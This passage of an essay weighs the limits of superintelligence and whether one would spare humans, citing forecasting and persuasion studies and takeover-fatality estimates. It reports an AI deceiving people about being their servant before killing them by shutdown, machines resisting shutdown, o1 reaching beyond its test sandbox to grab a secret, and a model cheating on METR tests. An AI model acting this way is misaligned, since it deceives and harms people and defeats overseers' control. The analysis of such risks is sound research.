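This is more than the radius of a disk, so one path could hit the next disk in the centre while the other missed it. Quantum mechanics rules out fixing the ball's position much more precisely without making its velocity less certain. So no mind, however intelligent, could predict more than about 12 bounces.

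Extra precision does little to extend a prediction. Placing the ball to within a millimetre lets someone predict about two bounces, and placing it ten million times as precisely adds only ten more. Weather forecasting has a similar problem. Heninger and Johnson report that simulations of the atmosphere are useful for a few days but after about ten days do worse than a guess based on the local climate.

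The calculation is sound, but it shows a limit on prediction more than on achievement. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that arguments of this kind would also show that people can't make good plans in a chaotic world, yet people often do. Heninger explains that professional pinball players manage it by catching the ball on a flipper and aiming for a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to them, which keeps it away from the chaotic parts of the table. In the forum discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, a commenter similarly suggests asking a superintelligence for plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things.

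People can also control systems that they can't predict. Nobody can say which way an upright broom will fall, but many people can balance one on their palm, because they correct each small error before it grows. A mind that noticed errors sooner would do this better. Averages may also be predictable even when individual events are not. Nobody can forecast the weather in London on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Heninger and Johnson warn that in some chaotic systems even the averages change unpredictably.

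They also suspect that chaos makes some human behaviour impossible to predict, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to control a person precisely for a long time. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, but nobody knows whether the whole brain amplifies atomic-scale uncertainty enough to change a person's decisions. Influence doesn't require such precision, since an advertiser can sell a lot of shampoo without knowing which viewers will buy it.

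### Problems that are too hard to solve exactly

Mathematics sets limits that would hold even in a perfectly predictable world. Suppose a driver has to visit 20 towns, starting and finishing in the same one. There are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible routes, and one more town would multiply that number by 20. For every known method that always finds the shortest route, the work grows explosively in the worst case as towns are added. Most computer scientists think no method can avoid this, but nobody has proved it. Even if each extra town only doubled the work, a computer a million times faster could handle just 20 or so more towns in the same time.

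These limits apply to finding the best possible answer to the hardest versions of a problem. In 1976 Nicos Christofides found a fast method whose route is never more than 50 per cent longer than the shortest, provided that going directly between two towns is never longer than a detour. Modern programs usually do much better. One has found a tour of 1.9 million places around the world that is provably within 0.05 per cent of the shortest. A superintelligence could hardly improve on that tour, but only because software written by people has already come so close to the shortest.

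Chess leaves much more room for improvement. Computers may never play it perfectly, because there are far too many possible games to check, yet ordinary computers easily beat every grandmaster. So we can't infer anything about how far machines can surpass people from the fact that nobody can find the best answer.

But good approximations are not always available. Suppose someone must make a series of yes-or-no choices to meet a long list of conditions. Each condition names three of the choices and is met if at least one of them goes the right way. Choosing at random meets seven-eighths of the conditions on average. Johan Håstad proved that no fast method can guarantee a better result, even when all the conditions can be met, unless the common belief that hard problems like this one have no fast solution is wrong. Cryptographers look for problems that are hard in nearly every case, such as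 reversing a good hash function. A superintelligence might be as unable to break a good cipher as we are, though it could still trick someone into revealing the key.

The hardness of these problems is partly conjecture. The Exponential Time Hypothesis holds that the work needed to solve such lists of conditions grows exponentially. Genewein and colleagues list candidate refutations of it produced by Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems. If one holds up, the work grows more slowly than exponentially, but it could still grow too fast for any computer.

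Some problems, such as telling whether any given program will eventually stop, have no general solution, and more intelligence can't change that. But programmers rarely need a method that works for every program. They can write a program simple enough to prove that it stops, and a more intelligent mind could prove this for more complicated programs.

### Waiting for evidence

Many questions can't be answered by thought alone because the evidence doesn't exist yet. In The Technium, Kevin Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that nobody could discover how cells age, or make nuclear fusion work, just by thinking about past experiments. He is right that if two theories fit all the existing data equally well, someone has to collect more to tell which is right.

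How long an investigation takes depends partly on the investigator's intelligence. Suppose that one of 1,000 samples is contaminated, and that a laboratory can run ten tests at once, each of which takes a month. Testing the samples separately could take 100 months. A cleverer scientist would number the samples in binary, using ten digits, and prepare one mixture for each digit, containing a little of every sample that has a 1 in that position. The positive tests would show which digits of the contaminated sample's number are 1, identifying it after a single month. But no scientist could finish sooner, because even one test takes a month.

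In medicine, a single test can take decades. To find out whether a drug taken at 50 helps people live past 90, researchers have to wait 40 years or find an earlier sign that predicts the result. Such signs can be misleading. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting this to save lives. In 1989, a large trial found that patients on two of these drugs died more often than those on a placebo. A superintelligence would probably choose better signs, but it would still need slow trials to check some of them.

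Such delays can severely limit how much research speeds up overall, as the Amdahl's law calculation showed, but they don't limit what a superintelligence could eventually learn.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, brings these limits together in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He suggests asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", much as economists ask how much more a farm would produce with one extra worker. If the farm has too little land, another worker adds very little. Amodei says intelligence likewise depends on other things, including data, the speed of experiments, and the laws and habits of human institutions.

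Diminishing returns don't imply a ceiling. Suppose that scientific progress *Y* depends on the amount of thinking *I* and the number of experiments *E* according to

*Y* = √(*I* × *E*).

Suppose a hundred times as much thinking, with no more experiments, brings ten times as much progress. Each further unit of thinking then adds less than the one before, but progress keeps rising. If every discovery instead needed a fixed number of experiments, extra thinking would soon add nothing. Some fields are probably closer to the first case and others to the second, and thinking can also make experiments cheaper.

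Amodei thinks the returns to intelligence are high. He guesses that AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. He runs a company that sells AI, so he has an interest in optimism. Still, his estimate is modest given that he assumes millions of copies of a system smarter than Nobel prize-winners, each working ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. The estimate isn't higher because research also depends on things other than intelligence.

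Some people argue that extra intelligence already brings human leaders little benefit. Swedish data suggest that chief executives are cleverer than average but are seldom the cleverest people in the country. AI Impacts explains this by saying that chaos reduces the benefit of extra intelligence, so other qualities, such as charisma, matter more. But it rejects the conclusion that people with narrow AI tools could effectively compete with a superintelligence. In its view, the argument shows that the difference in skill may be smaller than we would expect, not that it is close to zero. Differences among executives are also weak evidence about a mind far outside the human range.

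### Brains and civilisations

Chollet argued in a 2017 essay, *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, that a better brain would achieve little by itself. He described intelligence as part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment and a culture. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and children who grow up without human company don't develop normal human abilities. He thought most of our intelligence lies outside our heads, in civilisation.

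Chollet criticised the idea that intelligence gives its owner almost supernatural power over the environment. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that humans would seem to have such power to a chimpanzee. He also imagined showing the design of an air conditioner to someone from 1517, who wouldn't see that it could cool a house because they wouldn't know how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. In the same way, we might fail to recognise a much better mind's plans as solutions.

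The air conditioner is a poor example for Yudkowsky's argument, because people in 1517 had brains as good as ours. They lacked five centuries of discoveries, which is Chollet's point. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, make a similar argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They say that power, the ability to change one's environment, is what matters, and that people owe theirs to technology. Modern people differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, but would seem superintelligent to them.

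The comparison with chimpanzees supports Yudkowsky's argument much better. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in a young chimpanzee called Gua and raised her with their baby son for nine months. She learned to respond to many spoken phrases but never to speak. She was surrounded by human civilisation, but her brain couldn't make much use of it. Civilisation can't replace a good brain, although it makes one far more powerful.

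People had brains like ours for perhaps 100,000 years before anyone built a city, so a superior mind alone in a forest might not achieve much for a long time. But an AI system would start with our written culture, and a large collective of such systems would be a civilisation of its own. Yudkowsky says it makes no practical difference whether we describe a system as one agent or a hundred, as long as it pursues goals coherently. Chollet's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that an isolated mind could quickly become powerful, but a weak reason to doubt that a superintelligence could.

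### A prediction about forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor go further than Chollet by naming two tasks at which they think people are already near the limit. They predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They think this is particularly true when the humans work in teams, and especially when they use simple automated tools.

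Their reason is that these tasks have a high "irreducible error", which comes from randomness in the world. Suppose that an event has a probability *p* of happening and a forecaster gives it a probability *q*. If we score the forecast by its squared error, the expected error is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

If a candidate has a 70 per cent chance of winning and a forecaster says 60 per cent, the expected squared error is 0.22. Of this, 0.01 comes from the forecaster's mistake and 0.21 from the unavoidable uncertainty of the outcome. Even a perfect forecaster, who would say 70 per cent, would therefore do only about 5 per cent better.

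But the unavoidable part of the error depends on what the forecaster knows. If further research shows that the candidate has a 95 per cent chance, it falls to about 0.05. AI systems can do a great deal of research. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, describes how the company's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question. The system can do in half an hour what would take the forecaster a week. Some of the error that looks unavoidable may therefore come from documents that nobody had time to read.

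In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) said that its professional forecasters still beat AI and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. In the platform's spring tournament, 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of the evidence, reports that the professional team had beaten the bot team in every comparison up to that point. These contests test the prediction well because they compare AI with teams of trained people.

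In July the Forecasting Research Institute found that the best AI systems had probably caught up with skilled human forecasters on its ForecastBench test. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September AI systems came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal competition with hundreds of entrants. Forecasters on Metaculus had given a bot only a 15 per cent chance of winning.

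But a cup involves a lot of luck. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* says that each cup has about fifty questions, and that only two of the top ten in spring were in the top ten again partway through the summer. Even the forecaster who works with Preseen compares cup results to exhibition matches. The cup also ranks individual entrants, not teams, and some of its questions aren't geopolitical, such as one about restrictions on building data centres.

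So far, AI has roughly equalled the best human forecasters, which is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. *AI is not normal technology* refers to "now-falsified or soon-to-be falsified" predictions, and it goes too far if it counts this one as already false. Astral Codex Ten sensibly suggests watching whether AI levels off near the best human forecasters or keeps improving, and expects a decisive answer within two years. Even then, the answer might depend on the type of question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that experts think AI is still worse than top forecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock-market crash.

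### A prediction about persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on persuasion, from four experiments with almost 19,000 text conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, then chatted with a person or an AI system that tried to persuade them. Nobody told them which it was. After the chat, they rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The persuasive chats typically lasted 14 minutes.

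The human persuaders had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000 for all but the random group. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they chose the topics and spent about eight paid hours researching them. AI still beat every group:

| Human persuaders | Number | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
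| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coached debaters had practised against the AI that beat them and had seen what it would have written in their place. In the first two experiments, no individual's estimated effect was as large as the AI's average.

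AI's lead seems to come from how much information it provides. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to roughly the length and speed of the debaters' replies, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Speed mattered a great deal in these ordinary conversations, although Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that it is irrelevant to most tasks. However, the experiments banned copying and pasting, so they didn't test people who could use prepared text or other simple tools.

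More worryingly, false claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people could hardly tell when their partner was inaccurate.

People give up nothing by changing their opinion in a survey, so these three experiments don't test whether AI can persuade people to act against their interests. The fourth comes closer. People received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after chatting with AI or with one of 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence.

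Narayanan and Kapoor had explained in advance why they wouldn't accept a result like this. They discussed an earlier study in which AI tried to get people to give up a £20 bonus, and pointed out that people often donate to charity voluntarily. The objection is reasonable, because giving a pound to help children is very different from handing over one's savings to a fraudster.

The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among those who answered questions about their opinions, typically ten months after the conversation, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. Neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on new donations after four and a half months. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would make the effects last.

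The prediction about self-interest therefore hasn't failed, but the reasoning behind it looks weaker. Narayanan and Kapoor named persuasion as a task that people already do nearly as well as possible, yet in these conversations AI was much more persuasive than people with years of training and good incentives.

They don't appear to have replied publicly to these results. In a later guide on their site, AI as Normal Technology, they present their thesis as a worldview that can seem almost tautological to those who hold it. No tournament could refute such a worldview, which is why their two specific predictions are so useful. They also admit that it's unclear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses, such as poor calibration in forecasting and limited patience in persuasion. If a machine's endless patience doesn't count as outperforming people, the prediction about persuasion would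 be very hard to refute. A direct test would have to measure whether AI can talk people into seriously harming their own interests. No researcher could ethically run that test, so the first clear evidence may come from records of fraud.

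## Whether a superintelligence would have a use for humans

Writers disagree about what a superintelligence would do with people if it could do almost everything better than they could. Some think people would still be useful to it, so it would keep them. Others think people would be useless to it, so it would have no motive to rule them. A third group agrees that people would be useless but concludes that nothing would protect them, because the superintelligence would have no reason to leave them the land and sunlight they need.

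Which of these views is right depends on the superintelligence's goals and how much of the world it needs to achieve them, not just on its intelligence. All three views also assume that people can no longer stop it. While they can still switch it off, it has a reason to treat them well whether or not they are useful.

### Cheap and willing servants

In *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, the biophysicist Gregory Stock (2026) imagines a moderately clever AI that wants more electricity, memory and chips. It decides to let people provide these while convincing them that it is *their* servant. Stock points out that people already behave as this AI would like. They build enormous data centres, mine rare earths, neglect their families to improve AI and are starting to put it in control of weapons. He argues that no sensible AI would want to get rid of such cheap servants.

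People do all this for their own reasons, though. A company builds a data centre because it expects customers to pay for it, and it would stop building if they didn't. Human labour also seems to require little from a superintelligence only because people feed and house themselves from resources they already control. A human body runs on about 100 watts, but the average person's share of the world's energy use is about 2,400 watts. If a superintelligence controlled all the energy, it would have to count those 2,400 watts as part of what it takes to keep a human servant.

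A better reason for an AI to keep people alive is that it couldn't survive without human industry. A machine that prints the most advanced chips has about 100,000 parts, and thousands of companies help make them. If one chip in ten failed each year, an AI that couldn't get replacements would lose half its chips in under seven years, and its power stations would need repairs long before then. An AI that understood this would protect the people who maintained it, even if it didn't care about them.

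But this protection lasts only until machines can make and repair everything they run on, including the machines that do the repairs. Nobody knows how long that would take. A superintelligence should be good at engineering problems like this one, and people would probably help because they want cheap robots.

Stock describes how an AI could exploit this. It would wait a hundred years while people built robots to run the factories and came to rely on AI for food, power and transport. Then it would switch itself off everywhere. Within months 95 per cent of people would be dead, and the machines could later restart with the factories intact. Stock doesn't believe in such doomsday scenarios. This one also has weak points, since every important AI system would have to take part and the equipment would have to survive years of neglect. But in his story the AI can do without people as soon as robots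 run the factories, so AI's current dependence on people protects them only temporarily.

An AI's need for human workers would also stop protecting most people long before it ended. If robots did 99 per cent of the work of keeping the machines running, the AI would need people for the other 1 per cent, and that need would protect only the people who did that work.

*Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, from the companion website to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues against the hope that people could remain useful as partners. It points out that a person and a chess program together now play worse than the program alone. Doctors who combine their own judgement with an AI system's also often do worse at diagnosis than the system alone. These are narrow tasks, but the argument extends naturally to an ASI, which by definition outperforms people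 at virtually everything.

*Living with AGI* suggests a more specialised job for people, as emergency problem-solvers whom an AI keeps in case they think of something no machine would. A commenter objects that an AI that made people obedient and content might destroy the independent thinking it kept them for.

Being useful doesn't guarantee good treatment either. Farmers keep more than 20 billion chickens alive at any time because chickens are useful to them, but they treat most of these chickens badly.

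### Why trade might not save us

Economics seems to offer people more hope, because two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. This is the principle of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo set out in 1817. Suppose that an AI and a human can each spend a day on designs or on repairs:

| | Designs per day | Repairs per day | Designs given up for each repair |
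|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Human | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |

The AI is better at both design and repair, but in the time it takes to do one repair it could make ten designs, while the human could make only a fifth of a design in the time he takes to do one. Suppose they agree to exchange one design for one repair. The human does five repairs and receives five designs, instead of the one he could have made himself in that time. The AI uses the time it would have spent on those repairs to make 50 designs. It gives five to the human and has 45 more than if it had done the repairs itself.

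Now suppose that the AI could use the land and energy that keep the human alive to make 100 designs a day. If it took them, it would lose the 45 designs a day it gained from trade but make 100 more, for a net gain of 55. The arithmetic of comparative advantage is still correct, but it compares trading only with leaving each other alone, and the AI could also take the human's resources.

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* explains that Ricardo's model assumes both parties own themselves and can refuse to trade. England and Portugal could each make their own cloth and wine, so neither would accept a deal that left it worse off. If the king of England had conquered Portugal, he would still have wanted to divide the work efficiently, but the Portuguese would have had no guarantee of benefiting. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* concludes that an AI would trade with people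 who already had some other protection, but that the prospect of trade would not by itself protect people.

Even an AI that respected property might leave people unable to earn a living. In the example, the AI would pay at most ten designs for a repair, because that is all it would give up by doing the repair itself. A human who does five repairs a day therefore earns at most 50 designs. If he has to rent the land and energy he lives on, and the AI would pay 100 designs a day for them, he can't match its offer. *On comparative advantage and AGI* makes the general point that comparative advantage shows who should do which work, but the resulting wage may be too low to live on.

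Trade also becomes less worthwhile as the gap in ability grows. At first, the human's five repairs save the AI 72 minutes a day. If the AI becomes a thousand times faster at both jobs, the same repairs save it about four seconds a day, and it would probably spend longer than that telling him what to fix.

Some economists are more optimistic. *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that AI won't displace people as engines displaced horses, because people can specialise in tasks where AI is a poor substitute and would own the wealth that AI produces. This is reasonable for an economy in which people own the machines and courts enforce contracts, but nobody would effectively own a superintelligence that nobody could control.

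*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* quotes the economist Noah Smith, an optimist, conceding that the owners of AI could bid up the price of energy until other people couldn't afford food. Smith expects governments to prevent this. He may be right, but then people would be relying on political power rather than comparative advantage.

### Ants, mosquitoes and colonists

People who doubt that a superintelligence would trade with us often point out that we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) argues that we don't because we can't explain a deal to ants and they couldn't keep their side of it. Otherwise, they could clean pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, find leaks inside walls or leave our kitchens when asked. She estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 as sugar. For perhaps $5 a day, the colony could clean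 the floor of a small cafeteria, while a human cleaner costs $35 an hour.

A superintelligence could talk to us, so this obstacle to trade wouldn't exist. Even a very weak party can offer something, such as getting out of the way. But Grace admits that we may be worse placed than ants in one respect, because ants can do things that we can't, whereas at some point AI may be able to do everything that people do. She thinks this might come well after AI has become very powerful, in which case people would have some niche uses for a while.

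Commenters had a similar argument under *Comparative advantage and AI*, a post that criticises relying on trade for safety. One argued that giving mosquitoes a steady supply of cattle blood in return for not biting us would be cheaper than exterminating them, and that we don't do it only because we can't make an agreement with them. Another replied that we may soon be able to kill every mosquito. The first answered that if technology makes killing them cheaper, it may make blood cheaper too.

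This leaves out that killing the mosquitoes uses resources once, while supplying them with blood uses resources every year. If killing them takes a hundred times as much as feeding them for a year, anyone planning more than a century ahead would use less in total by killing them. A machine that expected to exist for millions of years would usually prefer extermination, unless it valued what it destroyed.

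The history of European colonies in North America supports both sides. The colonists' trade with Native Americans in furs and deerskins was huge, as another commenter points out in response to the post's claim that they didn't trade much. Massachusetts even accepted wampum, the shell beads of Native peoples, as legal money for a time. But the colonists also took most of the land. People can profit from trading with a weaker group for generations and still take its land once that becomes more profitable.

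### Intelligence without ambition

Perhaps a superintelligence wouldn't want to take anything. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American, Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that we confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because our ancestors had both. Among primates, clever individuals could rise in the group and have more offspring. But intelligence helps achieve goals but doesn't supply them, just as horns don't make an animal want to fight. AI systems did not go through natural selection, so they have no survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

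Zador and LeCun also point to Asian elephants, another clever species. Females live in close groups without a clear hierarchy, while males fight over mates. The sexes are presumably about equally intelligent, so intelligence can't explain the difference. Among humans, too, the people who seek power are rarely the cleverest.

They are right that a machine could be brilliant and have no wish to rule anyone. But a machine might resist being switched off even if it had no survival instinct. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch coffee if it's switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that. Money, energy and control over its surroundings would also help with almost any goal. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence, because agents with very different aims would want many of the same things as means to those aims.

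This reasoning shows what would help an agent, but a particular machine may not act that way. The coffee robot might obey a rule against resisting its owners, or care too little about coffee to resist them. Zador and LeCun mention Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids robots to harm people. But if machines need such a rule, their lack of an evolutionary history is not enough to make them safe, and safety depends on people managing to give them the right goals. Asimov wrote many stories about how his laws could go wrong. Today's language models also learn from human writing, which contains a great deal about survival and power, so they may have picked up some human ambitions without evolving them.

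In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky gives an example of a machine pursuing a goal persistently without anything like ambition. In 2024, OpenAI gave its o1 model a security test in which it had to break into a program and retrieve a secret string of text. The program had failed to start because of a fault in the test. The model searched the network and found it could reach the system that ran the test's programs. It tried to repair the broken program, and when that failed, it started a new copy with a command that printed the secret.

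The model was doing its assigned job by an unexpected route. This suggests that training a system to solve hard problems also makes it look for ways around obstacles, but it is no evidence that the model wanted power. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's tests is consistent with the same effect of training.

Developers could try to build a more easygoing superintelligence. Yudkowsky thinks competition would prevent this, because if a company's AI retired to the woods with a solar panel, the company would count it as a failure and build another. He adds that laziness might not last, since a lazy person who could create a tireless servant might do so because that could be the easiest way to get things done.

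The commercial argument is strong as long as many companies can build such systems. The argument from laziness is weaker, because a machine that wanted to avoid disturbing the world would have a reason not to create a servant that disturbed it. Yudkowsky's best point here is that if there are many superintelligences, it isn't enough for most of them to be modest, because a single ambitious one could take everything the others leave, unless they stop it.

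### Room in space

Another reason Stock expects peace is that humans and machines suit different places. We live in a thin, wet layer on the surface of a planet. AI, he says, does best in a cold vacuum and badly around water, so it would prefer space.

He is wrong about the cooling. Many data centres on Earth use water to keep cool, but a computer in space can lose heat only by radiating it, because a vacuum insulates, as it does in a thermos flask. A surface at 27 °C radiates at most about 460 watts per square metre, so a one-gigawatt data centre would need around two square kilometres of radiating surface. Still, space has constant sunlight and plenty of room, so a superintelligence might well expand there.

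The Sun is the most valuable resource near Earth. *On Eating the Sun* notes that it contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, and that the next star is 4.25 light-years away. A machine seeking as much energy as possible might build a Dyson sphere, which surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. Earth would freeze unless the machine left a gap for sunlight to reach it.

It would also have to start its expansion from Earth. Suppose that its industry here ran on nuclear power and that its energy use kept doubling. People now use about 2 × 10¹³ watts, and Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. After fewer than 13 doublings, the waste heat would equal the heat from the Sun. Since the heat a planet radiates grows with the fourth power of its temperature, the average temperature at the surface would rise from 288 kelvins to about

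288 × 2^(1/4) ≈ 342 kelvins,

or nearly 70 °C, if nothing else about the climate changed. Almost everyone would die long before that, even if the machine planned to leave for space the following year.

### Harm without hostility

Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, argues that a truly indifferent superintelligence would kill everyone. People often reply that the energy in living things is tiny compared with what is available in space. Soares answers that the machine would still consume life on Earth if doing so yielded more energy than it used, and that it could mine the asteroids as well.

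The energy in living things would be a poor reason to kill them, however. They contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, and burning them all would release roughly 2 × 10²² joules. The Sun puts out that much in about a twenty-thousandth of a second. A machine might want the fuel in its first few days, but after that the extra energy would make little difference. It could much more plausibly kill people unintentionally by taking the sunlight or overheating the planet.

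Soares also thinks people would be a threat because, even if they were helpless against the first superintelligence, they could build a second one to compete with it. He thinks killing everyone would be easier than monitoring them forever. A commenter replies that a machine with so much power could assign several superintelligent guards to every person using a tiny share of its resources. Both claims could be true at different times. Guards might take up too much of a new superintelligence's limited resources, while one that controlled the solar system could easily spare them.

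Yudkowsky calculates what it would cost to spare Earth its sunlight. The planet blocks a disc of radius *R* = 6.4 million metres at a distance *d* = 150 billion metres from the Sun. Its share of the Sun's output is therefore

π*R*² / (4π*d*²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about one part in two billion. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, the head of the luxury-goods company LVMH, for $77 out of a fortune of $170 billion. Arnault could obviously afford it, but he wouldn't send $77 to a stranger just because it was a small share of his money. In the same way, the size of the solar system isn't a reason for a superintelligence to leave us any of it.

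This is a convincing reply to the argument that space is big, but it is less convincing as a prediction of what a superintelligence would do, because rich people do pay for things they care about. After the fire at Notre-Dame in 2019, Arnault's family and company pledged €200 million to restore it, which is more than a thousandth of that fortune. Yudkowsky accepts that the outcome depends on wanting to pay, but argues that something would have to cause a superintelligence to want this.

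The history of horses fits his view. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1915 and only about 3 million by 1960, after cars and tractors had replaced most of them. In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that some of the remaining horses still had work and others had owners who loved them. They think people would likewise need to be useful or loved to survive, and they don't expect usefulness to last.

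### What a little concern would be worth

If sparing people takes so few resources, a superintelligence might do it even if it cared about them only slightly. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, makes this argument in a reply to Soares's post. He guesses that killing everyone would increase a superintelligence's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth. A trillionth of the world's annual income is about $100, and humanity spends far more than that on preserving forests, avoiding cruelty to animals and respecting gods that most people don't believe in. Christiano argues that with so little to gain, even a faint preference for or against people would matter more than the resources.

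Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Ryan Greenblatt, develops this into an estimate. Greenblatt thinks keeping people alive would probably delay a machine's expansion by less than a month. The expansion of the universe puts roughly one part in five billion of the reachable galaxies out of reach each year, so a month's delay would lose the machine about one part in sixty billion. Keeping people in shelters would require a smaller sacrifice than preserving the planet, and keeping them only as computer simulations would require an even smaller one.

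Greenblatt puts the chance that a superintelligence would have at least this slight motivation at 85 per cent. But a slight motivation may fail. A very impatient machine would find even a month's delay too expensive. Several machines in a race for resources might each be afraid of falling behind. A machine might also simply never get round to such a minor priority, as people often don't. He gives these failures a combined chance of about 20 per cent, which leaves

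0.85 × 0.8 ≈ 0.7

as the chance that a slight motivation exists and is enough to stop industrial expansion from killing people. People might also die in the struggle for power, or because the machine actively wanted to change or kill them. His overall guess is that if AI took control against its developers' wishes, about half of all people would die, with a 25 per cent chance that nobody survived.

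The calculation helps to separate the disagreements, though none of its inputs is a measurement. A commenter on Greenblatt's essay agrees with the structure but gives no more than a 10 to 15 per cent chance that a machine would care even slightly. In his example, such a machine might count each killing as a loss of 1, a star that people use as a gain of 10, and a star that it uses itself as a gain of 1,000. Killing eight billion people would then be as bad as losing eight million stars, so the machine would go to great trouble to avoid it. But it would never give people a star, because it would value that star 100 times more if it used the star itself.

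Soares thinks that making a machine care even slightly about people is nearly as hard as making it share human values in full, because it would have to care about people themselves rather than something that resembles them. A machine that liked having humans around might redesign them to suit it better, much as people who liked having wolves around bred them into pugs over thousands of years. Soares accepts that a machine might care about something vaguely human, and doesn't claim to be certain that we would all die.

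Christiano thinks it is overconfident to assume that a superintelligence would be completely indifferent to humans. He argues that preferences form in messy ways, and he knows of no intelligent system that would reliably care nothing about the civilisation that made it. He seems right that a mind trained on human writing is unlikely to be exactly neutral about people. But its feelings might not be friendly, and it might not want for people what they want for themselves.

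### Keeping options open

A machine with no feelings about people might still keep them in case they became useful later. James Miller, an economist, and three co-authors made this argument to future machines in an open letter, *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* (2023). Chakrabarti (2025), in *Epistle to the Successor*, updated the letter and tried to make its arguments less centred on humans. In *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?*, Miller says our best hope may be that even an uncaring superintelligence would see some practical benefit in preserving us. He cautiously puts humanity's chance of survival between 10 and 40 per cent.

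The argument is reasonable because killing everyone is hard to undo. Suppose that keeping people costs a billionth of the machine's resources, that the chance of their proving useful is *q*, and that they would then be worth a share *v* of those resources. Keeping them pays if

*q* × *v* > 10⁻⁹.

A one-in-a-million chance that people would turn out to be worth more than a thousandth of everything it had would be enough.

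But the same arithmetic can support killing them. If there is more than a one-in-a-million chance that people would deprive the machine of a thousandth of its resources, perhaps by building a rival, the risk would cancel the benefit. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities well enough to know whether the risk or the benefit is larger. A machine could also preserve most of the option of using people later without keeping them alive. It could store human DNA, every book and detailed scans of some brains, and then recreate a few humans if it ever needed them.

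In some versions of the argument, outsiders might reward the machine for sparing humans. It might one day meet aliens who would pay for living humans. Christiano suggests that it might suspect it was in a simulation run by someone who would reward it for kindness. Soares grants that a machine might save our brain scans to sell to aliens, but he finds most such hopes implausible and says they are not what people mean when they ask why AI wouldn't leave us alone.

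A commenter on Miller's letter worries that persuading a machine to preserve humans for their possible usefulness could lead to something worse than extinction, because that argument gives the machine no reason to make human lives worth living.

### What the machine would have to want

The disagreement about usefulness therefore comes down largely to a few assumptions about goals and about what the machine can do without us:

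| What the superintelligence wants | What it can do | Likely result for people |
|---|---|---|
| Something it can get with few resources | Anything | It leaves them alone, unless they threaten it |
| As many resources as possible | It still needs human industry | It keeps the people who maintain it |
| As many resources as possible | It can maintain itself | Nothing protects them |
| As many resources as possible, with slight concern for people | It can maintain itself | It may keep them alive cheaply |
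| Above all, that people live as they would choose | It can maintain itself | They live well, at its discretion |

Zador and LeCun are right about a machine in the first row. Stock's servants belong in the second, and Soares describes the third. Christiano and Greenblatt think the fourth is at least as likely. The definition of superintelligence requires only ability, so none of them can use it to show which row we would be in.

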